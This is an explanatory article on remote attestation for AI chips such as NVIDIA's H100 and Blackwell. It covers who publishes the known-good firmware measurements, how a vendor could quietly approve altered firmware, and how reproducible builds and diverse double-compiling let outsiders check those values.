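# Known-good firmware values for AI chip attestation: who publishes them, how others can check them, and what would expose a secretly approved change

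## How a chip's report is checked, and why the comparison values matter

Remote attestation lets a computing device show a remote party what hardware it is and what software it runs. The device sends a signed report, called an attestation, and the recipient compares its contents with values it already holds. AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, now support this, mainly for cloud customers who want evidence that the owner of a rented machine cannot read their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips release the keys for a protected session only after the attestation passes.

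Most of the report consists of hashes, short numbers that identify pieces of firmware. The recipient can interpret a hash only by comparing it with a list of hashes for acceptable firmware. Today that list usually comes from the company that made the chip. People disagree about whether that company's assurance is enough, and about what could replace or supplement it.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

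Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's control processors. It starts before any software the customer installs and controls, among other things, which memory an outsider can read. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from the generation before Blackwell, has several of these processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the system, reports that most of the code behind its protections is closed source, either built into the chip or released only as compiled binaries.

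A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing even one bit gives an unrelated number. If the function is sound, nobody can construct a second file that matches the first. A hash therefore identifies the exact program but doesn't show what the program does.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly those bytes. The signature does not show that the content is correct or safe. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. Certificates form chains that start from a root certificate the checker already has, and the key in each certificate is used to verify the signature on the next.

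### Measured boot and the extend rule

A chip starts in stages, and in measured boot each stage hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, the design document for Arm's open-source boot code, states that this process only records the code's measurements and does not authenticate the code. Secure boot blocks unapproved code by letting the chip run only firmware with a valid signature. NVIDIA's H100 uses secure boot to block firmware NVIDIA hasn't signed, and its measurements show which of the many signed versions is running.

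Many devices keep the record in a register that software cannot write to directly. Software can only extend it:

new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. In a toy version, every hash has two digits, and H of a number is its remainder after division by 97. The chip loads three components whose hashes are 17, 58 and 31, and the register starts at 00.

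| Component | Register before | Component's hash | Joined | Register after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 00 | 17 | 0017 | 17 |
| Main firmware | 17 | 58 | 1758 | 12 |
| Settings | 12 | 31 | 1231 | 67 |

The chip reports 67. If somebody alters the main firmware so that its hash is 59, the register goes to 13 and then to 70. If the original loader and main firmware load in the opposite order, the register ends at 22. Malicious firmware cannot erase the entry that reveals it, because the previous stage made that entry and entries can only be added. With two digits, anyone could work out by hand a further entry that brings 70 back to 67, but nobody can do this with a real hash of 256 bits or more.

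A single number that combines all the measurements does not show what went into it, so the device also sends an event log, a list of the individual entries. The recipient replays the calculation to confirm that the log produces the signed value. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a practitioner's April 2026 post about ordinary servers, gives an example of how many combinations there can be to track. Three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four operating-system kernels and three start-up disk images make 72 legitimate combinations for one model of machine. An H100's report instead has 64 separate measurement records, which the recipient can compare one at a time.

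Nothing measures the first stage, because nothing runs before it. That stage and the hardware that guards the signing key form the root of trust, which anyone relying on the report has to trust. The Trusted Firmware-A project justifies this by noting that nobody can change the first-stage code after manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source design for a root of trust that makers can build into data-centre chips. The rest of the chip sends its measurements to Caliptra, which stores them and signs reports with keys derived from a secret unique to each chip. Caliptra's published threat model includes manipulated measurements sent by the surrounding chip. The open design makes the root of trust easier to inspect, but its reports still depend on the rest of the chip.

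### The roles

The vocabulary in this section comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in 2023 as RFC 9334, divides the work of attestation among several roles, five of which matter here.

| Role | What it does | On an H100 in the cloud |
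|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The chip |
| Verifier | Checks the report and decides whether it passes | A program in the customer's protected virtual machine |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's decision | The customer |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign honestly | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | NVIDIA |

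NVIDIA is both the endorser and the reference value provider, which is normal. Birkholz and colleagues describe each as typically a manufacturer, and their architecture allows, but does not require, one organisation to hold several roles. The IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026), a draft format for publishing reference values, also allows distributors and device owners to provide them.

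Whoever runs the verifier decides whose comparison values to trust. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an update to the architecture that the IETF has approved, leaves it to the verifier's own policy to determine who may vouch for which component. If the verifier took this from the report instead, the device could choose who vouches for it. An operator who accepts the maker's values has therefore made a decision about trust, even if only by leaving a default setting unchanged.

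### Two things the verifier takes on trust

The verifier has to accept both that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and that the measured firmware is acceptable. These two claims are easy to confuse because the same company usually vouches for both.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 at manufacture. During start-up, the chip combines its secret with certain firmware measurements to derive the key that signs reports. A chain of five certificates connects that signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute another, and then checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. A verifier can also rule out the replay of an old report by sending a nonce, a random number that the device must include in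 what it signs. If all these checks pass, a genuine H100 signed the report recently.

The verifier still has to check whether the firmware is good. It fetches the reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed manifests with their own certificate chain, and compares them with the measurements in the chip's report.

Thaler and colleagues distinguish an endorsement, which describes a device's actual state, from a reference value, which describes a state the device ought, or ought not, to be in. A manufacturer can know that it burned a certain key into a certain chip, but whether a firmware version is acceptable is a judgment that can change. In their example, a manufacturer declares that a device with firmware measurement H is trusted, then finds a vulnerability and declares that a device with the same measurement is untrusted. Both statements carry valid signatures, so someone relaying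 them could pass on the old one and withhold the new one, and the verifier would need another channel to find out.

### One appraisal, three outcomes

In the toy chip example, the reference value provider has listed 67 as acceptable. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back a signed report.

Suppose the report contains the value 67, the certificates are valid, and the values match. The verifier passes the chip and may conclude that it runs exactly the firmware the provider intended.

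Suppose instead that the report contains 70, which is not on the list. The verifier rejects the chip because the report doesn't show an expected state. The cause may be an attack, but the operator may also have changed a setting or installed an update before the verifier fetched the new list. Either way, the verifier has detected a mismatch that someone can investigate.

Now suppose the report contains 70 and the provider has added 70 to the list. The main firmware is the altered version from before, which copies customers' data to a place where an outsider can read it. Every signature is valid, every comparison succeeds, and the report correctly identifies what the chip runs. The appraisal does not reveal the problem because it does not check whether the provider should have approved the firmware.

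Malte Poll and Paul Meyer argued in a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, that any trusted software vendor can run an attack by delivering the reference value of a malicious binary, because the customer can check only that the value is authentic, not what the code does. With nothing but the maker's values, a verifier can still catch a cloud operator who loads an unlisted version, or a thief who has changed a security setting, so the talk's subtitle goes too far in calling remote attestation "worthless" without builds that outsiders can repeat. But the verifier cannot catch the maker, or anyone who can act as the maker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify reference values compromises the whole process, and the provider has that power by design.

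### Quietly approving altered firmware

The threat is that a party whose approval is accepted by verifiers adds a measurement of changed firmware or settings to the reference values, and the people who rely on the result cannot tell that the change does something they would have refused. The party might be the vendor acting on its own, an employee with access to the signing process, someone who has stolen a signing key, or a vendor under government orders. The change may be only to a setting. CHIPS Alliance counts debug access among the settings a root of trust must measure, since debug access can let an operator read a customer's raw registers. Approving a measurement that leaves such access open would be as useful to an attacker as a backdoor.

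The definition excludes ordinary bugs, because nobody intends them, though a deliberate flaw can look just like one. It also excludes attacks that extract a chip's key and forge its reports. Those attacks defeat the part of the trust that depends on the endorser, and better reference values don't prevent them.

The deception works only if the altered firmware reaches the chip and its measurement reaches the verifier's list. How widely the vendor sends each one matters a great deal.

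A vendor can ship a secretly approved change to everyone in a routine update. Every customer worldwide then has the new binary and every verifier has the new value, so nothing looks odd. But the binary is evidence of the change, and anyone with a copy might reverse-engineer it, even years later.

The vendor can instead target a single customer, putting the altered firmware on that customer's chips and giving its verifier a list with 70 on it, while everyone else still sees 67. Far fewer people could then notice the change. But the target's list now contradicts everyone else's, so comparing it with another customer's list would expose the change. Nothing in the standard appraisal prompts customers to make that comparison.

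In a mixed form, the value goes into everyone's list but the binary goes to only one customer. Other customers who checked the list could then see an approved entry for a version they never received.

### Reports from chips that the verifier neither made nor runs

The danger may seem remote to a cloud customer, because NVIDIA has a great deal to lose and usually has no interest in one customer's data. It is harder to dismiss when governments want to use attestation to oversee AI.

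*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. In one proposal, chips would sign certificates of their own work, for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. Secure boot would make the record complete by ensuring that a chip always runs firmware that issues these certificates. Altered firmware with a valid approval could therefore omit some certificates and still pass the check.

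Baker and colleagues note that in typical implementations of secure boot, the hardware vendor approves the firmware. If the United States checked a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips under that arrangement, Huawei would decide what counts as acceptable firmware, and China would have to rely on NVIDIA in the same way when checking an American one. The inspected state also controls the building and may have legal power over the company that signs. A domestic regulator has a milder version of this problem when a private company in its country operates chips from a foreign designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer approval from the vendor to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys, but the new signer would still have to find out what the firmware does, and it too could secretly approve a change.

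People disagree about who should decide that a firmware value is good. The chip's maker knows its firmware best and already does this, but under a treaty it may belong to the side being inspected. People also disagree about who can check what the firmware does. For closed code, this requires either publishing the source so that others can rebuild it or letting someone examine it in confidence. A third dispute is over who can know that a version was approved. A public log of every approved version would help, even if nobody outside the company could read the code. All of these measures depend on the chip's hardware reporting its measurements accurately, since a compromised chip could run unapproved firmware and report an approved value.

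## Relying on the manufacturer's signed values

Today the chip's maker decides which firmware values count as good, and there are solid reasons to keep it that way, mainly that the maker knows the chip best. A company such as NVIDIA builds the firmware, designs the boards and sets the fuses, which are one-time switches that permanently fix parts of a chip's configuration. An outsider compiling a list of acceptable measurements would have to ask NVIDIA which combinations it ships. The IETF's draft format for reference values is based on the same idea, that the values for each component should ideally come only from whoever in the supply chain knows that component best.

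NVIDIA's memory repairs show how specific this knowledge can be. Some chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, have faulty memory channels. Instead of replacing such a chip, NVIDIA can have a fuse burned that permanently turns off the bad channel, and the chip then works normally. NVIDIA explained in an advisory to customers that the repair also changes the chip's measurements. Only someone with inside knowledge, such as NVIDIA, could tell a repaired chip from one that an attacker had modified. NVIDIA's drivers handle repaired chips correctly from version 550.127.05 onwards.

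Relying on the manufacturer's values also lets NVIDIA keep its source code secret from competitors, because every customer can use the hashes to check which version a chip runs. Security fixes are faster too, since the company that writes a fix can release new reference values along with it. If a second organisation had to approve every release first, customers would either wait for the fix or install firmware that their own verifiers reject.

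Defenders of this arrangement can also argue that it adds no new party to trust, because customers already have to trust NVIDIA not to have built a flaw into the silicon. For ordinary customers this is a good argument, but it overlooks the maker's ability to approve new firmware at any time after the chip leaves the factory, when its circuits can no longer be changed. The maker could do so perhaps for a single customer, and under pressure that did not exist when the chip was made.

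### From a firmware build to a verdict

NVIDIA's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) that get their firmware from two places. Flash memory on the board holds the video BIOS (VBIOS), which starts the chip. The driver, the software that operates the GPU from the host computer, loads further firmware onto it. NVIDIA therefore publishes separate Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) for the VBIOS and the driver. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that distributes RIMs describes them as products of the driver and VBIOS builds, so the same process produces the firmware and its reference values.

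NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* together give the rest of the sequence:

1. NVIDIA signs the manifest and puts it on its RIM service under an identifier. NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 is the manifest for driver 535.104.05 on the GH100, the chip inside an H100. A VBIOS identifier, such as NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001, has extra numbers for the variant of the board and chip.
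2. The customer's software asks the GPU for a signed report of its measurements.
3. The verifier finds out which driver and VBIOS versions the GPU has and downloads the two matching manifests.
4. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each manifest and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the signing certificates are still valid.
5. It compares the reported measurements with the listed ones and issues a result.

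The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service, can carry out steps 3 to 5 for a customer and return a signed verdict. The customer can instead run a local verifier, a program that makes the comparison on their own machine. They then don't have to trust NVIDIA to make the comparison, but they still have to trust NVIDIA's values, because the local verifier downloads the same manifests.

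Using another company's attestation service does little to reduce this reliance on NVIDIA. Intel's service, Trust Authority, checks Intel's own processors and forwards the GPU's report to NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's verdict and copies the verdict into its own signed result, although Intel (2026) calls the two services independent verifiers. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no result at all. Intel also offers the option of checking the GPU with a local verifier, which removes the live call to NRAS but still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation status.

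NVIDIA presents this centralisation as an advantage, and both of its reasons are fair. Organisations don't need to maintain their own stores of reference values, and an attacker who has broken into a customer's infrastructure cannot easily replace the values, because they are kept outside it. An attacker who did replace a manifest would also need a valid NVIDIA signature on the new one.

The verifier looks up the manifest for whatever version the chip has, so a match means that the firmware is a faithful copy of that version, but not that the version is recent. The RIM service still listed driver 535.104.05 in April 2025, long after NVIDIA had released the 550 series. Customers who want to exclude old versions with known flaws have to add that rule to their own policy, using the version numbers that the verifier returns.

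### What the chip measures

NVIDIA names six kinds of thing that its GPUs measure and that verifiers compare with the manifests:

- static hardware configuration, the parameters that define the GPU's baseline setup;
- firmware and VBIOS versions;
- hardware initialisation states, recorded while the GPU starts;
- runtime states and settings, which can change while the GPU operates;
- driver microcode, the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU;
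- signed opaque data, which NVIDIA describes only as signed proprietary data structures.

The list gives little detail, and at least one developer misread it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum last active in February 2025, the developer had assumed that the driver manifest held hashes of the driver itself. While working on something else, the developer compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system with full privileges, and attestation still passed.

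A reply in the thread explained why. The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The customer has to verify the kernel driver as part of the virtual machine, using the main processor's attestation. This division makes sense because the GPU can't reliably inspect the host's software. But somebody who read "driver: verified" in a result could easily think the kernel driver had been checked, and the modified driver would have handled the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU.

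The developer had also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not address this. If no such method exists, an outsider can confirm that a chip's value matches NVIDIA's but cannot independently work out what the value should be.

### What the verifier returns

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out the current version of the result format, which has six fields for the whole check and 31 for each GPU.

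| Subject | What the fields contain |
|---|---|
| Whole check | A true-or-false verdict, the format version, the issuer and subject, the nonce, and hashes of the detailed results |
| GPU's report | Whether the verifier could read it, whether its signature is valid and its nonce matches, the state of its certificates, and whether the firmware identity in the certificate matches the report |
| Driver manifest | Whether the verifier could fetch and interpret it, whether its format, signature and version are right, and the state of its certificates |
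| VBIOS manifest | The same six fields as for the driver manifest |
| Comparison | Whether the measurements match, and whether both manifests claim the same measurement |
| GPU | Architecture check, model, unique identifier, firmware maker, driver and VBIOS versions, secure boot, debug access, connections to network switches, any certificate warning, and the issuer and nonce again |

Most of the checks establish that everything is authentic. Only one of the 31 fields, "measres", gives the result of comparing the firmware measurements with the reference values. Secure boot and debug access have their own fields, so a customer can refuse a chip with debugging turned on even if the overall verdict is positive.

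Intel's documentation includes a sample result for a set of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, in which all the checks shown pass. The certificates that identify the chips expire on the last day of 9999, effectively never, while the certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in late 2027. NVIDIA tells users to move to a newer version when a manifest's certificate expires. Expiry therefore gives NVIDIA a slow way to retire old firmware, and it can use revocation in urgent cases.

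A customer who relies on NRAS learns that the measurements matched but doesn't see the measured values or the reference values. To keep a record of the reference values, the customer would have to download the manifests separately.

### The manifest formats

NVIDIA's GPU manifests follow an information model from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium that writes hardware security standards. The model describes what a manifest should contain, such as the firmware's maker, the product, the version and the expected measurements. NVIDIA writes its manifests as software identification (SWID) tags, an XML format, and uses them for all Hopper and Blackwell drivers and VBIOS releases.

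NVIDIA's sample file is for driver 590.16 on a Blackwell chip. Each entry has an index, a flag for whether the entry is active, and a 48-byte hash. Another field gives the number of alternatives, and the hashes are numbered from zero, which suggests that one index can have several acceptable values. A driver release that had to accept both repaired and unrepaired memory would need something like this. One signature covers the file, which also contains the certificates for checking that signature.

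The IETF's format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), is more general and uses a compact binary encoding. Its outer layer has an identifier and, optionally, a validity period, pointers to related files and the names of the organisations responsible. This layer wraps one or more "tags", which can describe hardware and firmware modules, describe software, or list which other tags are currently in force. Hardware and firmware tags consist mostly of short statements about part of a device, for example that measurement 2 on a certain network card should have a certain hash. Other statements link a device to its signing keys, or to test and certification results.

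Several features of CoRIM could give parties other than the manufacturer a role in approving or rejecting firmware. The creator of a manifest must sign it, but other authorities may sign it too, so an auditor or a regulator could add its approval without needing a new format. A verifier built on the draft's model also tracks which party vouches for each value, so a customer could refuse firmware that only the manufacturer had approved. Someone could also use CoRIM to publish a list of firmware versions to reject.

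CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. Draft 12 appeared on 1 November 2026, and that month it was in working group last call, a round of comments held before a document is sent on for approval. Its five authors include employees of NVIDIA, Arm and Huawei, which is some reason to hope that the same software will be able to read rival chipmakers' manifests.

NVIDIA already uses CoRIM for networking hardware. Its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* page lists four device families, ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, whose files follow draft 06. Because draft 07 had removed two outer layers from the format, contributors to an IETF wiki who examined a ConnectX-7 manifest in April 2025 had to strip off those layers before their tools could read it. They also found that the manifest's statements named NVIDIA but not the product, so software could not filter them by product.

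The meaning of the values, however, is much better documented for the network cards than for the GPUs. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* explains each index. Index 11 is a hash of the card's network firmware. Index 14 shows whether anyone has activated a debug token, a credential that unlocks debugging. The manifest lists the value for a card without a token, so a card with an active one would fail the comparison. The document also marks which measurements the manifest omits, including two hashes of the hardware configuration and the minimum firmware versions that the card accepts.

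### Values from cloud providers and operators

No single manufacturer can supply every value a customer needs. The forum exchange about the driver shows that a customer who rents a GPU in a protected virtual machine has to check the virtual machine as well. The cloud provider usually supplies the virtual firmware that starts the machine, so it is the natural publisher of reference values for that firmware. The customer chooses the operating system and the driver and can compute the values for both itself. One session may therefore depend on NVIDIA's values for the GPU, the cloud provider's for the virtual firmware and the customer's own for the operating system and driver, as well as values for the main processor.

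The cloud provider's list deserves more suspicion than NVIDIA's. Confidential computing is meant to free customers from relying on the provider's honesty, but they must still rely on it in part if the provider approves its own firmware.

An operator can also record the measurements of a machine it already trusts and use them as a reference. This may be the only practical method for values that vary between devices. For example, one of the hashes that NVIDIA omits from the ConnectX-9 manifest covers "instance-based" hardware configuration, which presumably differs from card to card, so a single published value would not match every card. An operator can instead record the value when a card arrives and check later whether it has changed.

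Comparing firmware with previously recorded values detects changes without any help from the maker. But if the firmware was already bad when the values were recorded, later matches won't reveal the problem. Updates are also difficult to check this way, because a secretly altered release and an ordinary security fix would both produce a mismatch. The operator would have to ask the maker which one it had received.

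### When a genuine chip fails

The same dependence appears when attestation fails for no clear reason. The user lripoll96 reported such a case in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, an issue on nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository for attestation software. On 19 February 2026, an H100 in a protected virtual machine on Google's cloud failed attestation after a reboot. It passed on 1 March after a fresh start, then failed again on 2 March after an automatic reboot. Further reboots didn't help, but fully stopping and starting the virtual machine did.

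Only measurement 9 was wrong. The signatures, certificates, nonce and version numbers were correct. The unexpected value was identical both times, so random corruption is unlikely, and the GPU was probably in a specific state that the manifest doesn't list. lripoll96 asked what measurement 9 stands for and whether NVIDIA documents the meaning of each index. The user could have looked up the measurement's meaning for a ConnectX-9 card.

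In this case the fields for secure boot and debug access were also blank, which lripoll96 attributed to a known problem. A customer whose policy required debugging to be off would have had no value to check. This is one user's experience on one cloud, though the post refers to an earlier issue about the same index.

Sometimes the manifest itself is missing, and then even a good chip cannot pass because there is nothing to compare its measurements against. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective buyer of the H200, another Hopper chip, asked whether anyone had attestation working. The buyer had found a report that the RIM service had no manifest for one of the H200's VBIOS versions, although a manifest for a different version had since appeared.

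NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users not to run versions that have no manifest, and to report the problem to NVIDIA and the machine's owner. It lists possible causes of a mismatch, ranging from incorrect settings to an altered device or "harmful activity". It advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch persists, it advises them to stop using the device or software and tell the machine's owner. In a cloud, that owner may be the party that attestation is supposed to guard against.

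None of these failures involved a known attack. It is good that the system detects such small differences, but they are hard to interpret. With the memory repairs, five older driver versions could reject genuine chips, and NVIDIA suggested that customers cite its advisory to their security teams as confirmation that no breach had occurred. The explanation was plausible, but a customer who cannot derive the expected values cannot independently confirm it. If harmless failures are frequent, operators could also come to treat a mismatch as a nuisance and clear it by restarting the machine.

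### Fleet Intelligence and export controls

Until recently, the main users of these manifests were cloud customers protecting their own data. NVIDIA is now extending their use to oversight of the companies that operate its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to fight smuggling by letting operators verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. NVIDIA said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

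This is a new role for this kind of fleet-monitoring software. NVIDIA called the service optional when it first described it, and most of its functions concern power use, temperature and faults. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects the data and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that operators can see what it collects.

To attest a GPU, the agent gets signed measurements from it and sends them to NRAS, which compares them with the manifests and returns a pass or a fail. Checks run daily or on demand, and operators can see the results. NVIDIA offers this attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The tool can monitor Hopper chips but cannot attest them, so it provides no cryptographic evidence about an H100 or H200 that somebody has moved or modified. According to NVIDIA's installation guide for the agent,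 this form of attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

NVIDIA's description of the attestation mentions manifests from VBIOS builds but not from driver builds. If the check is limited to VBIOS manifests, it would miss changes to the firmware that the driver loads. A match with a manifest also doesn't show where a chip is, so the location evidence has to come from another part of the tool.

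Under this scheme NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values, runs the verifier and delivers the verdict. The US government may be comfortable with that, since it has jurisdiction over NVIDIA. A foreign operator has more reason to hesitate, because it has to accept a verdict on its own compliance from its supplier.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves that the values came from somebody with NVIDIA's signing key and that nobody has changed them since. NVIDIA describes a successful attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs "authentic NVIDIA firmware". The word "authentic" is accurate because it doesn't imply anything about what the firmware does.

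None of NVIDIA's six kinds of measurement covers what the customer ran on the GPU either. Another developer asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the report could identify the program or AI model that had run on a chip (*Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*).

A valid signature also cannot show that NVIDIA gave everyone the same list, and none of the 31 fields would reveal a manifest made for a single customer. The RIM service could tell customers apart because NVIDIA's sample commands send a key from the customer's developer account with each request and, according to its privacy notice, the company collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities. There is no evidence that NVIDIA has used this information to serve different manifests.

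Customers who wanted to compare their lists would already have some of what they need. According to the IETF wiki, in April 2025 the RIM service provided the full list of manifest identifiers, and its reply for a single manifest included a hash of the file and the date of its last update. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX manifests with the firmware releases, which gives customers a second copy to check against, though from the same company.

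## Rebuilding the firmware from public source

Two customers who find that their manifests match can rule out a list made for only one of them, but they still don't know what the approved firmware does. Supporters of reproducible builds think a reference value deserves trust when anyone can compute it from source code they can read.

A build turns the source code that programmers write into the binary that a chip runs. It is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always give a bit-for-bit identical binary. A vendor that secretly approved altered firmware would then risk exposure, because either the published source would contain the alteration, where readers could find it, or the approved binary would differ from the one that everyone else builds.

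Few customers would do this work themselves, but Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) point out in *They don't care about this* that a few skilled people can audit the code, rebuild it and publish the values for everyone else. A rebuilder is an independent party that repeats builds and publishes whether the results match.

### From source code to a reference value

For a chip's firmware, the process would go like this:

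1. The vendor publishes the source and names the exact version it used, usually by a hash.
2. The vendor also pins the compiler, libraries and settings, which means naming the exact version of each, ideally by hash.
3. A rebuilder downloads all of these and runs the build on a separate machine.
4. The rebuilder hashes the resulting binary in the same way as the chip does.
5. The rebuilder compares the hash with the vendor's manifest, and a verifier can compare it with the chip's report.

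Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, writes the calculation as μ(β(e)), where e is the source code, β is the build and μ is the hardware's measurement procedure. In a test on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected environments for running programs in the cloud, two enclaves each rebuilt the other's image from source and calculated the measurements it should report. The verifier then acts as its own reference value provider. Rebuilding and measuring an image took about 100 times as long as hashing its source, and Imamura expects a wider gap for more complex programs. For firmware, it would make more sense to rebuild each release once and keep the result.

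If NVIDIA published its firmware source, outsiders might still get stuck at step 4, because they would need to know which bytes go into each of the chip's measurement records. The developer who asked on NVIDIA's forum how to reproduce the measurements got no answer on that point.

Outsiders can't produce the vendor's signature because they don't have the private key, so a rebuild has to handle the signature separately. F-Droid, an app store that builds open-source Android apps from source, does this routinely. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Android signature covers the hash of the unsigned app, and that the developer attaches it afterwards. F-Droid can therefore build the unsigned app and compare it with the code the developer signed. If a developer has declared an app reproducible and the two don't match,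 F-Droid doesn't publish that version. Firmware could work the same way. If a chip's measurement covers the signature as well as the code, the rebuilder can copy the published signature into the rebuilt file before hashing it.

### Why the same source can give different binaries

Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, for reasons that have nothing to do with security. Wilde and colleagues list the usual causes:

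- Timestamps: many programs include the date and time of their own compilation.
- Build paths: compilers can record the name of the folder that held the source.
- File order: file systems list the same files in different orders, and the build may process them in that order.
- Archive metadata: an archive stores the dates and owners of the files inside it.
- Compiler randomness: some compilers generate random identifiers.
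- Uninitialised memory: whatever was left in a piece of memory can end up affecting the output.

The toy chip shows how a small difference between builds can change the hash. Its hashes are remainders after division by 97, and its main firmware has the hash 58. Suppose this firmware has two source files. "Access" controls who may read memory and compiles to 31, and "copy" moves data and compiles to 20. The build joins the two results in whatever order the file system lists the files, then appends the day of the month.

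| Build | File order | Day | Binary | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's release | access, copy | 10 | 312010 | 58 |
| Outsider, two weeks later | access, copy | 24 | 312024 | 72 |
| Same day, different file system | copy, access | 24 | 203124 | 06 |
| Outsider, with order and day fixed | access, copy | 10 | 312010 | 58 |
| Vendor, with "copy" secretly altered | access, copy | 10 | 318510 | 59 |

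The outsider's 72 is a harmless mismatch, but the hash alone doesn't distinguish it from the mismatch that the altered file causes. The outsider would have to compare the binaries to see that only the date differs. Once the vendor sorts the files by name and sets a fixed date, every build from the unaltered source gives 58. Adding the loader and the settings with the extend rule then gives 67, the value that a chip running the unaltered firmware reports. If the vendor approved 70 and said it came from the same source, no rebuilder could reproduce it.

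Most of the real causes have equally routine fixes. For example, GCC, a widely used compiler, has an option that replaces folder names with a fixed name.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Pinning the tools makes builds match, but it also makes every rebuilder use the same compiler. If that compiler secretly adds a backdoor, all the rebuilders will get the same bad binary and report a match. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how to hide this behavior from anyone who reads the compiler's source.

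Thompson first changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second change, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. He could then compile this version once, install the binary and restore the original source. From then on, anyone who used the installed binary to compile the clean source would get another compiler with both changes.

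The attack works because the C compiler is written in C, so an older compiler always produces the next one. Thompson gave a harmless example of how information can survive in the binary after someone removes it from the source. To add the symbol \v for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the tab's code number, 11, in the compiler's source. After one compilation the number is in the binary, and the programmer can replace it in the source with \v.

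Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used his compiler against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Wheeler's defence checks the suspect compiler against a second, unrelated one. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, s its published source and T the second compiler, and let c(s, X) be the result of compiling s with X.

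1. Compile s with A. The result, c(s, A), should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build is not yet reproducible and the test cannot go ahead.
2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), will have different bytes from A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave in the same way.
3. Compile s again, this time with the compiler from step 2. This gives c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare the final result with A, bit for bit.

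A doesn't run during steps 2 and 3, so it can't reinsert anything. If the source describes A accurately, the compiler from step 2 behaves as A should and produces an identical copy of A. If the final result differs, either one of the test's assumptions is wrong or A contains something that isn't in its source.

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) objects that Wheeler's method assumes at least one trusted compiler. It does, but T can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't tamper with this particular source in the same way as A. A tester can make matching tampering unlikely by choosing a compiler that comes from a different developer, is older than A, or runs on a different kind of machine. An attacker would then need to have corrupted several unrelated compilers in advance.

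Wheeler first demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. His 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and applied the method to GCC itself and to two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted.

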